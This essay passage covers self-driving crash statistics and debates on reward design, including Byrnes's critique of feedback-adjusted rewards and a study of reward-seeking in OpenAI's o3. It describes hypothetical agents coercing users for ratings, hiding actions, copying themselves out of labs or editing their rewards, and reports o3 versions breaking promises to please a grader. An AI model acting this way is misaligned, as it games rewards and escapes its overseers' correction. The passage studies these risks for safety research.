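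### How often do these cars crash?

These failures occurred in cars that crash much less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

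| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even nine would have been a reduction of almost 85 percent.

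Waymo chose the method, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly one per 780,000 miles. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers, with 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

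The institute could not make the same comparison for Cruise or other companies, because they don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver. The results for Waymo also don't extend to every kind of road. Quartz (2026) notes that the company's data come from urban roads it has mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways.

Crash figures also leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars can have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that parents care about. A town that judged the cars only by injuries would have good reason to welcome them, but it would miss most of the behaviour that led to the school-bus recall.

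## Silver and Sutton's proposal for adjustable rewards, and the dispute over it

Tesla, Cruise and Waymo each changed their software after regulators or the public objected to something their cars did. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, sketch a way to make such corrections part of training by letting users' feedback adjust the reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this would not make a powerful agent safe. Part of the dispute concerns the possibility that even an agent trained on a perfect reward could learn aims that differ from it.

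### From a request to a reward

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, and they want the rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they come from measured results. For example, people who eat a cake can report whether they liked it, whereas an expert who scores the recipe is judging it in advance. An agent that learns from the expert's scores can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton list many other possible grounded signals, including exam results, energy use and profit.

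No single signal suits every request, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network compute the reward. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and its observations of the world, and outputs one number. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

Suppose a commuter asks her self-driving car to make the trip to work less stressful. The car times the trip, counts how often it brakes hard and reads her heart rate from her watch. At first, the network subtracts 1 from the reward for each minute and 2 for each hard braking, and ignores her heart rate.

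| Route | Minutes | Hard brakings | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | First reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 25 | 1 | 15 | −27 | −42 |
| City streets | 30 | 4 | 8 | −38 | −46 |
| Side streets | 34 | 0 | 4 | −34 | −38 |

Under the first reward, the car learns to take the motorway. The commuter hates sitting between lorries and gives most of these trips poor ratings. Her ratings are lowest when her heart rate rises most, so the network starts subtracting 1 for each extra beat per minute. The side streets now have the highest return, and her ratings improve.

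Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They describe it in words, but it can also be put in symbols. Let θ stand for the settings of the reward network, π_θ for the best policy under those settings, and F for the average feedback that users give a policy. The system searches for

max over θ of F(π_θ)

Finding π_θ takes a great many measurements, which the car collects by itself, but choosing θ takes only occasional ratings. The proposal still reduces to a single number because, as Silver and Sutton add in a footnote, one can also view the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward and the network's output as a means of earning it.

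### The part that users can't supply

This approach has an advantage over a fixed weighted sum because the commuter never had to say how many minutes a calm trip is worth, which she probably couldn't have done. It would also give another passenger a different trade-off. The Gigaflow agents had adjustable weights too, but a designer had to set them.

The designer still has to choose the signals. If the car can't measure the commuter's heart rate or otherwise detect her tension, no setting of the network will make the car respond to that tension. The designer also has to decide which parts of the reward can be changed by feedback. If the commuter is often late and gives her highest ratings to trips on which the car speeds, the network will learn to reward speeding, unless the designer has made the speed limit something feedback can't change.

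Ratings are also a poor way to learn about rare events. At one collision per 800,000 km, a commuter who travels 5,000 km a year would have a collision to rate once every 160 years on average. The designer could pool ratings from many users, but would still be learning how large the collision penalty should be from people who had just been in a crash.

The people who live on the side streets don't rate the trip. The car makes the commuter's morning calmer by driving past their homes, and her feedback doesn't reflect the effect on them. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could recognise when it causes people concern or distress and change its behaviour. Those people might include the residents, but the designer would have to decide whose distress counts and how much.

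### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that plan at least as well as people do. Under the adjusted reward, the best commute returns −38, so not commuting, which returns 0, would be better. A capable car might therefore report a fault every morning. The commuter would complain, and the network would add a reward for arriving. The car could then raise its ratings by telling her that cars with low ratings get scrapped. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives an extreme version, in which an AI gets positive feedback from people by kidnapping their families.

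Feedback can only select among the rewards the network can produce. Byrnes argues that feedback doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave terribly under every one of them, which he expects but hasn't proved. For a car that can only steer, brake and choose a route, most of these rewards lead to harmless or annoying behavior. The argument gets stronger as the agent's options grow, and it is consistent with the result of Marklund and colleagues about agents that can find the best policy for any reward.

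Also, a reward can depend only on what someone or something detects. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a car loses 20 points whenever someone reports it for passing a stopped school bus, and gains 1 point each time it passes instead of waiting. If people report one pass in a hundred, the car gains an average of 0.8 points per pass, so training will teach it to keep passing.

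Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on actions and events that an outsider could observe, and he counts almost all published rewards among them. People seem to work differently. Someone alone at an empty junction may feel bad about running the stop sign because they imagine what a friend would think. Byrnes takes human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. He calls for a field of reward function design to work out how they do this, and says he doesn't have all the answers. A non-behaviourist reward would depend partly on what the agent was thinking, so its designer would need some way to read that from a neural network.

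### A correct reward and the wrong aim

Byrnes separates two ways training can go wrong. One is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as in the boat race. The other is goal misgeneralisation, where the reward can be sound but the agent learns an aim that matches it only in the situations it trained on. An example is the agent that kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved.

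This can happen because many agents plan using a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow, rather than the reward function itself. Training moves the estimate towards the rewards the agent receives, but the estimate may be badly wrong in situations the agent hasn't encountered.

Suppose a taxi receives a reward of 10 for stopping where its passenger is waiting. In the town where it is trained, passengers always wait at bus stops, so the taxi learns that reaching a bus stop is worth 10. In another town, a passenger waits outside a pharmacy, and the taxi drives to the bus stop across the road. The reward function gives 0 for this and would have given 10 for stopping at the pharmacy, so the reward function didn't cause the mistake.

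If the taxi keeps learning, it will correct the mistake. A common method moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. With a fraction of one tenth, the estimated value of an empty bus stop falls from 10 to 9 after one wasted trip, and below 5 after seven. That is tolerable when the taxi only misses passengers, but a fatal crash leaves no second chance. Byrnes worries about plans that also leave none, such as an agent copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its own reward function.

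His clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation come from people. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would rate the drug as good, but they act on their learned values, which rate it as bad. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to match their values. This is wise from the person's point of view, but a programmer who wrote the reward function for such an agent would find its behaviour much harder to predict.

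### Turner's argument about what reward does

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks people misunderstand what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and that this doesn't require the agent to want reward or even have a concept of it.

In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is making decisions about rubbish when the button is pressed, so the training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. Later the robot works out that the button controls its training. It could press the button itself, but this would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and less rubbish would end up in bins. If the robot has come to care about putting rubbish in bins, it therefore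 has a reason not to press the button.

One reply is that training selects agents with high rewards, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that mainly aim to do so. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours reaching goals, reaching red objects and seeking reward.

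Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and instead ask what each reward will teach. On this view, a reward is a way to teach behaviour rather than a measure of how good an outcome is, so asking whether it expresses what people want misses its purpose. Designers of driving rewards often treat them this way. The Gigaflow team, for example, gave a tiny bonus for facing along the lane, presumably to teach better driving and not because they valued the alignment for its own sake.

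Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent already makes some decisions because it expects reward, training can strengthen that habit. He also limits the essay to a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, and says he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a paper on language models by researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI systems. It examines whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader, the program that scores its work, will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

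Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Each set had about 4,600 documents, which described what people and graders prefer but not how models behave. If the first copy uses its grader's preferred style much more often than the second copy uses that style, the model is following the grader.

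Both conflicting preferences have to be stated, because in early trials that stated only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Putting the preferences in the prompt was also unreliable, because some models recognised that they were being tested and chose the users' style for that reason. To check the method, the team trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

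They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one long capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied by test. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column is the odds of a broken promise in the first condition divided by the odds in the second, calculated here from those rates.

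| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it saw any documents, the later version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. It became mostly honest only when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Both sets of documents made the earlier version more honest, perhaps because they mention honesty so often. In a separate comparison, an open model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

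These results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument. A language model is trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have the reward-focused thoughts that Turner says training could strengthen. But the results don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. It might please the grader as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish this from valuing reward itself.

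It is also unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it during a training course, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. A driving network like Gigaflow's isn't trained on text about graders, so the taxi's mistake about bus stops seems a more likely problem for it.

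### Why varied training may not solve it

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training. If the coin appears in different places, an agent can't rely on running to the end of the level, and if some passengers wait at pharmacies, it can't rely on driving to bus stops. But variety may also encourage an agent to seek the reward itself.

*Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis, based on a toy model of training. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

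Suppose a household robot has a separate habit for each chore and one general strategy, which is to guess what the grader will check and do that. Each habit starts out 100 times as strong as the general strategy. Every practice round strengthens both the general strategy and the habit for that chore by 1 percent. After 1,000 rounds of one chore, that chore's habit is still 100 times as strong as the general strategy. If the robot spreads the 1,000 rounds evenly over ten chores, each habit gets only 100 rounds while the general strategy gets all 1,000, so the general strategy ends up about 77 times as strong as any habit.

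Turner had also acknowledged this possibility, saying that tasks as different as mazes and sonnets might all reinforce thinking about reward. Most arguments of this kind are qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

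Varying where passengers wait during training can expose an agent's fixation on bus stops, but not its reward-seeking. An agent that correctly guesses what earns reward will drive to the passengers wherever they are and receive full reward. Højmark and colleagues conclude that adding more training situations isn't enough, because training wouldn't penalise a reward-seeker that guesses correctly.

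### Can feedback keep correcting the agent?

Silver and Sutton's main reply to such worries is that nobody has to get the reward right the first time. They take the example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People already manage each other this way, by setting a goal and changing it when they notice someone gaming it. Silver and Sutton accept that this approach carries "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

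Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, unlike a fixed system. A taxi that had learned to look for passengers at bus stops would eventually stop looking there. They think learning from experience may also naturally limit how fast AI improves itself, because experiments in the physical world take time. But they concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

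This is a good answer for the commuter's car because its mistakes are mostly small, she notices them, and the car can't stop her from giving a poor rating. Byrnes agrees that adjusting the reward after each failure works today. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Until then the method would keep producing better products, so its success wouldn't show that it was safe for more capable agents.

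The experiment on o3 suggests that feedback could partly fail well before that. If a model follows its grader, a penalty for breaking promises may only teach it that this grader checks promises. It would then keep its promises where it expects the check, but might not elsewhere. The developer would see fewer broken promises and could easily conclude that the problem was solved.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to behave well in some areas can improve its behaviour in others. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated work in which OpenAI had rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. They trained a small open model on about 51,000 attempts at various prompts. It improved in areas they hadn't trained it on and did better on alignment tests, but the gains in other models were much weaker. This is evidence against the idea that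 trained agents always learn something other than what their trainers intended. It doesn't settle whether they have learned what was intended, since a model that tries to please graders would also do well on alignment tests.

### Is this still a problem of specification?

If specification means finding and writing a reward function that represents what people want, it doesn't cover goal misgeneralisation. The taxi at the empty bus stop had a reward that ranked the pharmacy first. Bowling and colleagues' theorem could guarantee that such a reward exists, and a designer could write it down correctly, but neither would have made the taxi look for its passenger.

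The claim that the difficulty is only one of specification loses most of its content if "specification" includes everything the designer chooses, such as the training towns, the starting network and the time at which training stops. Much of this work does resemble writing a reward, because the designer has to anticipate that passengers may wait outside pharmacies. But the original claim was that a suitable reward exists and somebody has to find it, and no comparable theorem shows that suitable training exists.

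The narrow sense of specification matters even more for an agent that seeks reward. Such an agent will behave well wherever the reward it expects matches what people want, but it may also look for places where the two differ. It could then find errors that an ordinary learner would never come across, such as the gap at the end of the red-light line in the Tartu simulator.

The reward that best matches what people want may also work poorly for training, as Sony's racing team found when it tried to assign blame for collisions.
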